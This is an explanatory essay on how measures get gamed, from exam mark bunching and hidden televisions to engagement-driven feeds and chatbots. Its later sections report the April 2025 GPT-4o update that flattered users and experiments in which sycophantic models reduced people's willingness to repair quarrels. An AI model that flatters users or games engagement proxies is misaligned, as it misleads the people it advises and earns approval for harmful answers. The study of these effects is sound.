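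To check whether excluding pupils explained Kentucky's reading gains, a researcher used individual pupils' scores to estimate how the excluded pupils would have done, and the gains remained. A critic told Education Week (1999) that the method compared "apples to oranges". The estimate was inexact, but it is some evidence that Kentucky's pupils eventually read better. Teachers had reported broad changes to their teaching as well as test preparation, so the same rewards may have produced both inflated scores and real learning.

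An audit measure can cover just a sample of people. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* describes a study in which pupils in 20 schools took three tests other than the state's own, and the results raised serious questions about gains on the state test. An insurer could likewise give a few hundred randomly chosen members a treadmill test each year, as long as the results never affected anyone's discount.

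### Scores that bunch at a threshold

When a reward depends on reaching a threshold, the people who would otherwise just miss it have the most to gain from gaming the measure. In Colombia, households qualified for welfare programmes if their score on a poverty index fell below a cut-off. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found a sudden break in the distribution of scores exactly at the cut-off.

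The break appeared when local officials received the formula, and it was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests gaming. People's actual poverty doesn't obviously explain either pattern. Without such evidence, a break might be innocent, because an index can happen to produce certain scores more often than others. Officials had also found ways to use the system before they knew the formula. An earlier version of *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* reports that the number of household interviews initially rose around local elections.

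Bunching can also show how much gaming there is. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, studied about 1.6 million New York City exams from 2004 to 2010. Students needed 55 or 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma, and teachers at their own schools marked the exams.

An analyst can fit a smooth curve to the number of students at each mark, leaving out the marks near the pass mark, and use it to predict how many students should have those marks. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and the curve predicts 1,000 students at each mark from 60 to 65. In fact, 600 students got each mark from 60 to 64, and 3,000 got 65. That is 2,000 fewer students than predicted just below the pass mark and 2,000 more at it, so markers probably raised about 40 per cent of the 5,000 exams that should have narrowly failed.

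The real figure was 44 per cent of exams in the range where a small change could make the difference, or about 6 per cent of all exams. Dee and colleagues had to exclude several innocent explanations:

- **Retakes.** Students who fail may keep trying until they just pass, so the researchers used only each student's first attempt.
- **Conversion of marks.** Two different raw scores sometimes become the same final mark, which makes that mark about twice as common. The researchers adjusted for this.
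- **Students aiming for a pass.** Only markers had the conversion charts, so students could hardly aim for exactly 65.
- **Honest second marking.** Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64. Correcting random errors would have lowered some marks as well as raising others, but the extra maths and science exams were almost all at exactly 55 and 65.

Later reforms provided even better evidence. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that scored just below the threshold, and manipulation fell by about 80 per cent. In 2012 teachers from other schools began marking the exams at central sites, and the manipulation disappeared.

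Bunching is weaker evidence of cheating when honest people can see their score and stop at the threshold. Singapore's step scheme pays extra points at 10,000 steps, so many walkers with 9,600 on their phones will presumably walk a little further. An investigator would then find a large bunch at 10,000 even if nobody had faked a step. A smooth distribution doesn't prove that everyone is honest either. If New York's teachers had added five marks to every exam, the whole distribution would have shifted without any bunching.

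### Answers that change when a question starts to matter

People may start answering a question differently once they think the answer affects what they receive. To test this, an organiser can ask the question to some people, chosen at random, and ask the others a different one.

Indonesia's government decides who gets benefits by interviewing about 25 million households on their homes and possessions. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2015 experiment in which the researchers and the government varied the questions at random across all 34 provinces. Interviewers asked about flat-screen televisions in some provinces and the number of rooms in others. Separately, they asked about phone SIM cards in some provinces and toilets in others.

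About six months later, the national statistics agency ran its regular survey of some 300,000 households, which has no effect on benefits. Reported television ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower in the provinces where the benefits interview had asked about televisions. About 11 per cent of households reported owning one, so the difference was about 15 per cent in relative terms. It remained statistically significant after correcting for testing four questions at once, but had disappeared a year later.

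Banerjee and colleagues calculate that false reporting accounted for at least 96 per cent of the drop in reported television ownership. For the number of sets in people's homes to fall by 15 per cent within six months, sales would have had to fall by 61 per cent. They obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90 per cent of the market, and found no fall.

The other questions made no detectable difference to people's answers. An interviewer walking through a house can see the rooms and the toilet, but owners can hide a television under a tarpaulin. If the government had used the answers, denying a television would also have raised many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other questions. The government kept its formula secret and left all four questions out of it, so people were responding to what they thought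 would count.

People gave false answers in the survey even though it carried no reward, so it would have made a poor audit measure. Someone who compared it with the benefits interview might have found that the two agreed, because people had hidden their televisions in both. An audit measure has to be one that people don't believe will affect them or, better still, one they can't influence. The sales figures met that condition because no household had a reason to falsify a shop's records.

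### A jump when a machine replaces the reporter

When people are judged by a figure they report, automating the reporting can reveal what they had been leaving out. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) examined what happened when Chinese cities automated their monitoring of air pollution, using data on PM10 (particles up to 0.01 millimetres across).

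The researchers compared readings from just before and just after each city switched to automatic monitoring, when factory activity and traffic should be much the same. Comparing one year with the next would prove little, because pollution changes with the weather and the season. They made 654 such before-and-after comparisons, using the different days on which cities switched. Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had included only about 74 per cent of the PM10 in the air.

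A new instrument might also read higher than an old one even if nobody has tampered with either. To check, an investigator would ideally run the two side by side for a while, with someone independent reading the old one. Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting across China was greater in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. This pattern makes it less likely that a difference between instruments is the full explanation, because officials in dirty cities had more to hide. It doesn't rule this out, because poorer cities may also have had worse equipment.

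The false readings probably harmed people who relied on them. Online searches for face masks and air filters, which strongly predict purchases, rose after automation. Residents had apparently been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

An employer could use the same test when its fitness scheme replaces exercise diaries with trackers, especially if different offices switch on different dates. A sudden fall in recorded exercise after the switch would suggest that people had exaggerated in their diaries. But many trackers are bad at recording some activities, such as weightlifting, so the employer should compare only the activities that both methods can capture.

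### A change in who is being measured

An organisation can improve its results by choosing easier cases, without falsifying anything. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass operations, by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the data don't include.

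Suppose a hospital operates on 900 healthier patients, of whom 2 per cent die, and 100 sicker ones, of whom 12 per cent die. Its death rate is 3 per cent. It then turns away 50 of the sicker patients and operates on 50 more healthier ones, and the rate falls to 2.5 per cent. But if 20 per cent of the patients it turned away die without the operation, 10 of them die instead of the 6 who would have died with it.

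Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They judged how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before treatment. They also followed heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation. Hospitals have little chance to choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency.

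| Change in patients' earlier hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

Bypass patients became healthier in the two states that published death rates, while heart-attack patients did not. Surgeons across the country had been extending the operation to healthier people, which explains some of the change without any gaming, but the comparison with other states controls for this trend. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the published rates had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

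Very ill patients seem to have been turned away from operations that would have helped them. Among heart-attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the share who returned with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent, and repeat heart attacks also increased. One version of the analysis found more deaths in this group, but another didn't. Healthier patients gained slightly.

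Among people who had the operation, the death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point. Earlier researchers had taken similar falls in New York as a sign of better care. Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall they found to the change in who had the operation. An investigator who studied only completed operations would have missed the harm, because the data would have left out the patients surgeons turned away.

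The published rates also did some good. Teaching hospitals took a larger share of the sickest heart-attack patients, so more of these patients probably reached skilled doctors. A hospital that starts admitting healthier patients may therefore be sending difficult cases somewhere better. To distinguish this from avoidance, an investigator has to follow the difficult cases wherever they go.

California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness instead of by operation, so a hospital couldn't remove a heart-attack patient from its figures by refusing to operate. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence of patient selection in these two states, and heart failure among heart-attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without such reports. The fall may be a real improvement, but the researchers doubted that the two states' reports had much influence on doctors at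 the time. Their study covers at most the first four years of the New York and Pennsylvania reports, and they say the long-term effects could be better.

### Repairing or retiring the measure

Once an organiser has found gaming, it can correct the data, lower the reward, change the weights or abandon the measure. The right choice depends on how and why people gamed the measure.

**Correcting the data** works best for totals. A statistician who knows that Indonesians understated television ownership by 1.7 percentage points can add those points back, but can't tell which families failed to report a television. In New York, the bunching test estimated how many exam scores markers had raised, but didn't identify which ones. To correct individual results, someone would have to mark the exams again.

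It is usually better to change who makes the record, as New York did with its markers and China with its monitors. This removes false entries, but it doesn't help when people game the measure with true ones. A perfect log of bypass operations would still leave out the patients surgeons refused, and better satellite maps closed almost none of the gap in carbon credits.

**Lowering the reward** helps only if the reward is what drives the gaming. In New York, it apparently wasn't:

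| | Share of near-miss exams that markers raised |
|---|---|
| Before the city and federal governments judged schools by results | 60% |
| After both had begun to do so | 42% |
| Schools in an experiment that offered staff bonuses | 41% |
| Comparison schools without bonuses | 44% |

The experiment offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam results. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers raised marks to help students avoid the consequences of failing. Cancelling the bonuses would therefore have done little to stop this, because students would still have needed the marks to graduate.

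Suspending a reward also penalises people who earned it honestly. In Kentucky, reviewers wrote in a draft report that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" unless the state changed how it ran the test. Education Week (1998) reported that if lawmakers followed the advice, teachers would wait at least two years for their reward money. Some educators feared the delay would make the programme lose credibility. An organiser could pay the rewards it has already promised and suspend only future ones, unless it can show who cheated.

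**Changing the weights** makes sense when some parts of the record are still sound. Indonesia could give more weight to rooms and toilets than to televisions, for the same reason that the Kenyan app gave more weight to calls than to texts. An organiser can also change what the score covers, for example by judging hospitals on everyone who has a heart attack. If people game a threshold, the organiser can give a small reward for each step towards the goal, so that reaching any one point earns little. That wouldn't work for a diploma, because a student either gets one or doesn't.

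**Retiring the measure** is the last option when an audit measure shows no improvement over several rounds and no repair has worked. It is also right when the measure harms the people it is meant to help and nobody can redesign it. Kentucky's legislature had replaced KIRIS by 1998, six years after its introduction. Education Week (2001) reports that people complained its scores couldn't be compared with national results, and that researchers thought the scores too inaccurate for judging schools.

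Scores on a new test may not be comparable with scores on the old one, and early gains may again come from familiarity. The state can at least link the results by giving both tests to a sample of pupils for a year or two. An organiser may also be able to remove the reward and keep using the old measure to describe a population. The false answers about televisions had disappeared from Indonesia's survey within a year, which suggests that a distorted measure can sometimes become reliable again.

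Some people will be worse off when gaming stops. Dee and colleagues estimate that raising a student's mark over the threshold increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. It also reduced the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because students moved on without a good grasp of the basics. A school that stops raising marks should offer extra teaching and a retake to students who narrowly fail. This would give the weaker students another chance to graduate and help the stronger ones learn what they had missed.

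## Measuring whether online platforms and AI assistants do their users good

Teachers in New York raised marks and householders in Indonesia hid televisions because they, or people they cared about, stood to gain. On a video platform or in a chatbot, the measure can be gamed through the product itself. A company scores the product by how its users behave and adjusts it to raise the score, and the adjustments change how users behave. The users have nothing to gain from a higher score, and most don't know it exists.

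### When the product games its own score

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to leave people better off, and judges it by how many messages they send. Every week its engineers give ten versions to random groups of users and keep the version that gets the most messages. A version may win because its answers are so useful that people bring it more problems, but it may also win because it ends every answer with a question, or because its answers are too vague to act on without asking again. Messages would rise in each case, so the engineers could unintentionally end up with a chatbot that gets more messages without helping people more.

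The product can also raise its score by changing its users. A feed can gradually make people like whatever it shows them, and a chatbot gets more messages from someone who no longer makes decisions without it. The score can also rise because unhappy users leave. If 900 users rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 100 rate theirs at 3, the average is 6.6. A new version that drives away the unhappy 100 raises the average to 7 without making anybody happier. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the company has to follow everyone who received the new version, including those who stopped using it.

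Some of the usual defences against gaming don't work on software. Secrecy made gaming harder for phone owners in Kenya, but a company can't hide a score from the system it is training on that score, and it can't deter an algorithm with a fine. However, a company can easily give different versions of its product to random groups of users, which few town councils could do. This lets it find out how a change affects almost anything it is willing to measure.

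### What the available signals cost

The signals a company could use differ in how soon they arrive, what they cost and how a product can raise them without helping anyone:

| Signal | Delay | Cost | How a product can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and time spent | Seconds | Almost nothing | Gripping or long-winded content |
| Return visits | Hours or days | Almost nothing | Habit, or problems left unsolved |
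| Thumbs-up ratings | Seconds, but few users give them | Very little | Flattery |
| Surveys inside the product | Minutes or days | Some of the users' patience | Cheering people up just before they answer |
| Follow-up surveys | Weeks | Payments and reminders | Changing how people judge their own lives |
| Randomised withdrawal | Weeks | Paying people to go without | Making it unpleasant to stop |

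The slower signals tend to reflect wellbeing more closely but supply far less data. A feed may record hundreds of actions by one person in a day, while a monthly follow-up survey produces one set of answers from each person who replies.

In randomised withdrawal, researchers pay a random group of users to stop using a product and compare them with users who carry on. Of the signals in the table, only this one directly tests how people would have fared without the product. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and found a small improvement in their wellbeing. But such a trial removes a few people while their friends stay, so it can't measure the harm done by a platform that people use only because everyone else does. A short trial can also make a habit-forming product look better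 than it is, because people may feel worst in their first weeks without it.

### What Twitter users engaged with and what they wanted

Social media companies mostly rely on the signals that arrive fastest. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave users what they wanted.

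In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, while covering the page so that they couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. They then showed each person both sets together in random order and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

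The recent tweets made a fair comparison because they came from accounts the user had chosen to follow. An algorithm might show someone angry tweets because they follow angry people. Even among tweets from the same accounts, the user might prefer the angry ones, so the researchers also asked users about each tweet.

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose were more emotional and more hostile to the other political side than the recent tweets, and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so by that measure the algorithm was an improvement.

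Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, so a survey that asked only about happiness would have favoured the algorithm too. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious, since platforms tend to keep algorithms that bring people back.

The researchers showed the tweets in random order, which kept either set from benefiting by coming first, but they did not assign people to different feeds. The study therefore shows which tweets the algorithm favoured and people's immediate reactions to them, but not how months of using either feed would affect their wellbeing.

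As an alternative, Milli and colleagues ranked the tweets they had collected by how much each user said they valued them. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's existing views, so giving people what they say they want may also cause problems.

Platforms already make some use of such answers. At a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, participants agreed that surveys about individual posts could improve user retention. But people answer surveys far less often than they click, so their answers are harder to predict. Engagement still dominates, although *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the feeds of 715 American users of X, describes it as at best an indirect proxy for what users say they value.

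### Separating lasting value from temptation

People often choose a video on impulse and rate it after some thought. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) uses the difference between these choices and ratings to estimate how much good a video does. Like the model of moreish content, its model allows people to act against their own interests, but it covers which item they pick rather than how long they stay.

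Each item has some *enrichment*, the value that the user really wants to obtain, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. Both affect what people choose and how they rate it:

Choice score = *a* × enrichment + (1 − *a*) × temptation

Rating = *b* × enrichment + (1 − *b*) × temptation

The user picks whatever has the highest choice score. The method assumes that *b* is larger than *a*, so enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices. If *a* is 0.25 and *b* is 0.75, which are typical values in the researchers' simulations, the two equations give

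Enrichment = 1.5 × rating − 0.5 × choice score

The table applies this to an invented user, who can always do something else instead of watching:

| Option | Rating | Choice score | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 6.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 3.75 | 7.25 | 2 |
| Scrolling through another app | 2.25 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Revising for an exam | 7 | 3 | 9 |

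Suppose the user would otherwise scroll through another app. A platform that ranks by clicks recommends the cat videos, which the user watches, gaining an enrichment of 2. A platform that ranks by ratings recommends the documentary, but the user finds the other app more tempting and gets only 1 from scrolling there. The science show is the best recommendation, because it is tempting enough to watch and gives 6. If the platform also offered the cat videos, the user would pick those and get 2 instead of 6.

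If the user would otherwise revise for an exam, even recommending a documentary does harm, because it draws them away from something better. In that case, the platform would do the most good by recommending nothing, though few companies would want to do that.

One of the researchers rented the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it unwatched after four months. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, and the experience taught them the importance of alternatives.

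Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with full knowledge of these values should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user does something else. Real platforms would have to estimate the values and might need brief surveys to learn how much people get from their alternatives.

In simulations, including one built from real film ratings, the method beat recommendations based on clicks or ratings alone. But the researchers had to simulate the clicks, and their simulated viewers behaved as the model assumes, so the results are weak evidence about real people. The method suits film and video services, where people choose what to watch, better than feeds of short posts, which people read as soon as the posts appear.

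### Thumbs-up ratings and flattery

Users often rate a chatbot's advice before they have acted on it, unlike film viewers, who have usually seen the whole film before they rate it.

Ratings matter more for chatbots because developers use them in training. People compare answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this works well when people can judge an answer immediately, for example by running code. It works less well for advice about a marriage, because what somebody wants to hear may differ from what would help them.

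On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further training signal. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

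Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The user trial was unlikely to expose the problem, because people who enjoy flattery will like a flattering model. The ratings had the same weakness, so the trial was a poor measure for auditing them.

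OpenAI made this diagnosis itself and blamed a combination of changes, so its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from ratings. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, are better evidence that ratings can reward harmful answers. The researchers found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They then had participants discuss conflicts with either a flattering model or a more critical one.

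Participants who received flattery became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship with the person they had quarrelled with. They also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again. Only the participants rated the answers, not the people on the other side of the quarrel. A company that chose a model by ratings or return visits would therefore have chosen the one that made people less likely to apologise.

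These experiments measured what people intended to do shortly after a conversation. "Dependence" here means trust and a wish to return, which is much weaker than being unable to cope without a chatbot. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel. But flattery shifted people's views regardless of who was at fault, which is enough to make approval a poor measure of the quality of advice.

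### Predicting who will come back

If people return to a chatbot that flatters them, counting return visits won't show whether it does them good. Companies still have a strong interest in predicting those visits. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta estimates how a new version of its assistant will affect engagement before any user has tried it.

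A randomised test of a new version takes seven days, and the company can test only some of its candidates. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. Each candidate answers the same 4,832 prompts, and the classifier scores its answers. A formula then predicts the change in engagement from these scores and other facts, such as whether the candidate is a more capable type of model than the current one.

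The researchers checked these predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, of which 68 showed a clear change in engagement:

| | Classifier alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| No clear change in the experiment | 17 | 17 |

All 31 of the classifier's reversals came from comparisons between models of different capability. What the classifier had learned from past conversations about return visits did not carry over to a different type of model. The formula corrected the direction mainly by accounting for capability. For models of similar capability, which engineers compare most often, the formula was not shown to be better than the classifier alone.

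Even a perfect prediction of return visits would not measure whether users benefit. Someone who gets a complete answer to a tax question may have no reason to come back for weeks, while someone who gets a confusing one may return within the hour. Li and colleagues make the same point and reject their score as a measure of welfare. They use it only to decide which candidates to test first, and leave the decision to release a model to randomised experiments and human review.

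This restraint is sensible but offers limited protection. The experiments also measure engagement, so they could show that a version brings people back without showing whether it does them any good. Engineers also use the score to choose between versions of a model during training, so versions that bring people back are already favoured, whatever rule the company later applies to releases.

### Time spent with an assistant

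OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have studied how time spent with ChatGPT relates to loneliness and dependence. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotion, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. No one read the conversations. Most contained few such signs, and a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users.

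Averages can hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose 99 users in 100 gain 0.2 points on a ten-point wellbeing scale and the other loses 5. The average rises by about 0.15, so the product seems to be doing good. A company should therefore also report how many users' wellbeing fell sharply.

The other study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice designed to be engaging. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice, so a company that judged the versions by time spent would choose the engaging voice.

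Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting scores. But they chose how long to talk, and some may have talked more because their month was going badly. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the engaging voice increased the time people spent but did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. Heavy use may therefore be a warning sign of harm without causing it.

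The researchers also found that users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This is weaker evidence for a benefit of voice than it seems, because comparing people with equal use undoes some of the balance that random assignment created. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice, but a text user who spent that long was unusually keen.

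Loneliness fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could explain the fall, since everyone in the study used a chatbot. Average use was close to the required five minutes, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Confiding in AI companions

Some services encourage longer and more personal conversations. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

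People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users. The difference was larger among those who used them intensively and those who were more willing to confide in them. Confiding in another person, by contrast, tends to improve wellbeing, according to Stanford University's (2026) account of the study.

The design can show that confiding in a chatbot and low wellbeing go together, but not that one causes the other, because the researchers did not assign people to confide or not. An unhappy person may have more to confide and nobody else to tell. In support of this explanation, people with smaller social circles were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and more willing to confide in them. Even if that explanation is right, the conversations could also be making people less happy, because a chatbot can't confide in return and time spent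 with it may replace time with friends.

Across all users, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing. This seems to contradict the ChatGPT experiment, but the two studies measured use differently. Fang and colleagues measured minutes, while Zhang and colleagues used a questionnaire that covered emotional involvement as well as frequency. According to Stanford University, people who felt proud of their chatbot use or found it meaningful scored well on wellbeing. People who take pride in what they do may simply be happier, whether or not it involves a chatbot.

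It is also hard to say who counts as a companionship user. Only 12 per cent of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51 per cent described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who shared their chats, 93 per cent had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. A company that asked users only about their main purpose would miss most companionship use.

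An experiment could give better evidence of cause. For example, a company could randomly vary how often its chatbot asks users about their private lives, then compare wellbeing between the groups some months later.

### Asking again after a few weeks

One trial has combined random assignment with a later follow-up. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their wellbeing*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95 per cent answered further questions two to three weeks later, so such follow-ups are practical, at least with paid volunteers.

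Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. More than 60 per cent did so even when the problem was serious. Immediately after the conversation, their wellbeing was slightly lower than that of people who had discussed hobbies, perhaps because hobbies are more fun to discuss. By the follow-up, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

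A survey without a control group would have made the advice look effective. People who followed it rated it about one point out of five higher than those who did not for making them feel better, and their wellbeing improved more. But the same was true of people who followed the chatbot's advice about hobbies. People who followed advice may have already been readier to change their lives, or more inclined to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

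The trial shows that users can follow an AI assistant's advice without a matching benefit. A company that counted how many users took the advice would have recorded a great success. The trial doesn't prove that advice from AI is useless, because everyone talked to a chatbot and a benefit common to both groups would not have shown up. It also covered only a single conversation with members of the general public, so we may learn little from it about people in crisis or about months of use.

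Control groups are just as important for judging new features. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, others a version that knew their answers to a survey, and the rest a version with no personal information. How useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Without a control group, a company that added memory and saw users feel closer to the chatbot over the week might have credited the memory with a change that would have happened anyway.

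### Scoring what assistants do

A developer who can't wait for a follow-up can test how an assistant behaves before anyone uses it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, compares ten models on 809 metrics. Each metric describes a behaviour classed as good or bad for users. The researchers simulate conversations with users of different backgrounds, and a language model judges whether the behaviour occurred.

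Across 48,540 conversations, the models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided undesirable ones in 53.1 per cent. They did worst at supporting learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9 and 16.3 per cent. The models differed much more in avoiding undesirable behaviours (a range of 38.6 percentage points) than in showing desirable ones (15.9 points).

Experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed, which is respectable but leaves about one disagreement in six. The test also works out at only six conversations per metric for each model, so a model's score on a single metric could easily reflect chance. Chance affects the overall rankings less, but they changed depending on how the metrics were weighted.

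ImpactBench scores how models behave, not how people fare. Predicting wellbeing from its scores means assuming that these behaviours have the effects earlier research suggests, and have them for the particular user. Guiding a pupil towards an answer counts as good behaviour, but an accountant with a noon deadline may just want the finished spreadsheet. Good behaviour may also have little effect. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, reviewers judged only 0.09 per cent of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, and a filter removed those, yet participants showed no measurable benefit compared with chatting about hobbies.

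The benchmark is more convincing as a way to find faults. If OpenAI had tested for flattery, it might not have released its April 2025 update. But if developers start training models to score well on published metrics, a high score will become weaker evidence that a model behaves well outside the test.

### Training assistants for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, in which companies offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing instead of their immediate approval. People would choose whether to use it, and could ask the assistant to carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them like a coach. The company would judge the mode by results measured days or weeks later, such as less regret and more progress towards the user's goals. The ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising.

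*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) also argues for long-term aims. Users notice at once when an assistant saves them effort or comforts them, so ratings capture those benefits. Any loss of skill or growing dependence takes longer to appear. The paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise.

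One objection is that the company would be deciding what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues answer that users would choose the mode, and that the assistant would explain its disagreements in terms of the users' own goals and let them overrule it. They accept that defaults and labels could still steer people. This answer seems good enough for an adult who asks for help finishing a thesis, because the company doesn't need a theory of wellbeing to check whether the thesis gets written.

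The answer works less well when people want different things at different times. Suppose the nurse who orders salad in the morning and crisps at night asks a coach to help her eat well. If she can switch the coach off at nine in the evening, her night-time choice prevails. If she can't, the company is enforcing her morning choice against her wishes at night. Letting her switch it off after a short delay might be a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to judge which choice deserves more weight.

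Slow feedback is also hard to trace to its causes. If someone exchanges 500 messages with an assistant in a month and then answers one survey, the company can't tell from the answer which messages helped. A new job may have affected the answer more than all of them did. The company can still compare two versions of the assistant by assigning people to them at random, because other influences average out across large groups. It would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. A large company could recruit that many, though it would have to protect some very personal data.

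Training is harder because the developer needs to know which answers to reward. Anderson and colleagues suggest rewarding behaviours that psychologists link to wellbeing, or training a second model to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. Both would give quick feedback, but they are still proxies. A model that predicts wellbeing could fail as Meta's classifier did, which got the direction wrong when applied to a different type of assistant. Comparing the results of whole conversations would be more direct but is the most expensive option.

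Even measures of long-term results could be gamed. An assistant could raise users' measured progress towards their goals by talking them into easier ones. Regret is an especially risky measure, because one way to reduce it is to convince people that they were right. Flattery had this effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so training an assistant to minimise regret might bring back the flattery that the new mode was meant to prevent.

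For now, the case for measuring long-term wellbeing is much stronger than the case for training on it. Anderson and colleagues suggest using follow-ups first for evaluation, and for training only once researchers have validated them. A company could offer the new mode to a random half of the people who ask for it, put the rest on a waiting list, and follow both groups for several months, including anyone who stops using the assistant. If it later trains on one result, such as progress towards users' goals, it should keep another out of training, such as what close friends report with the user's consent.
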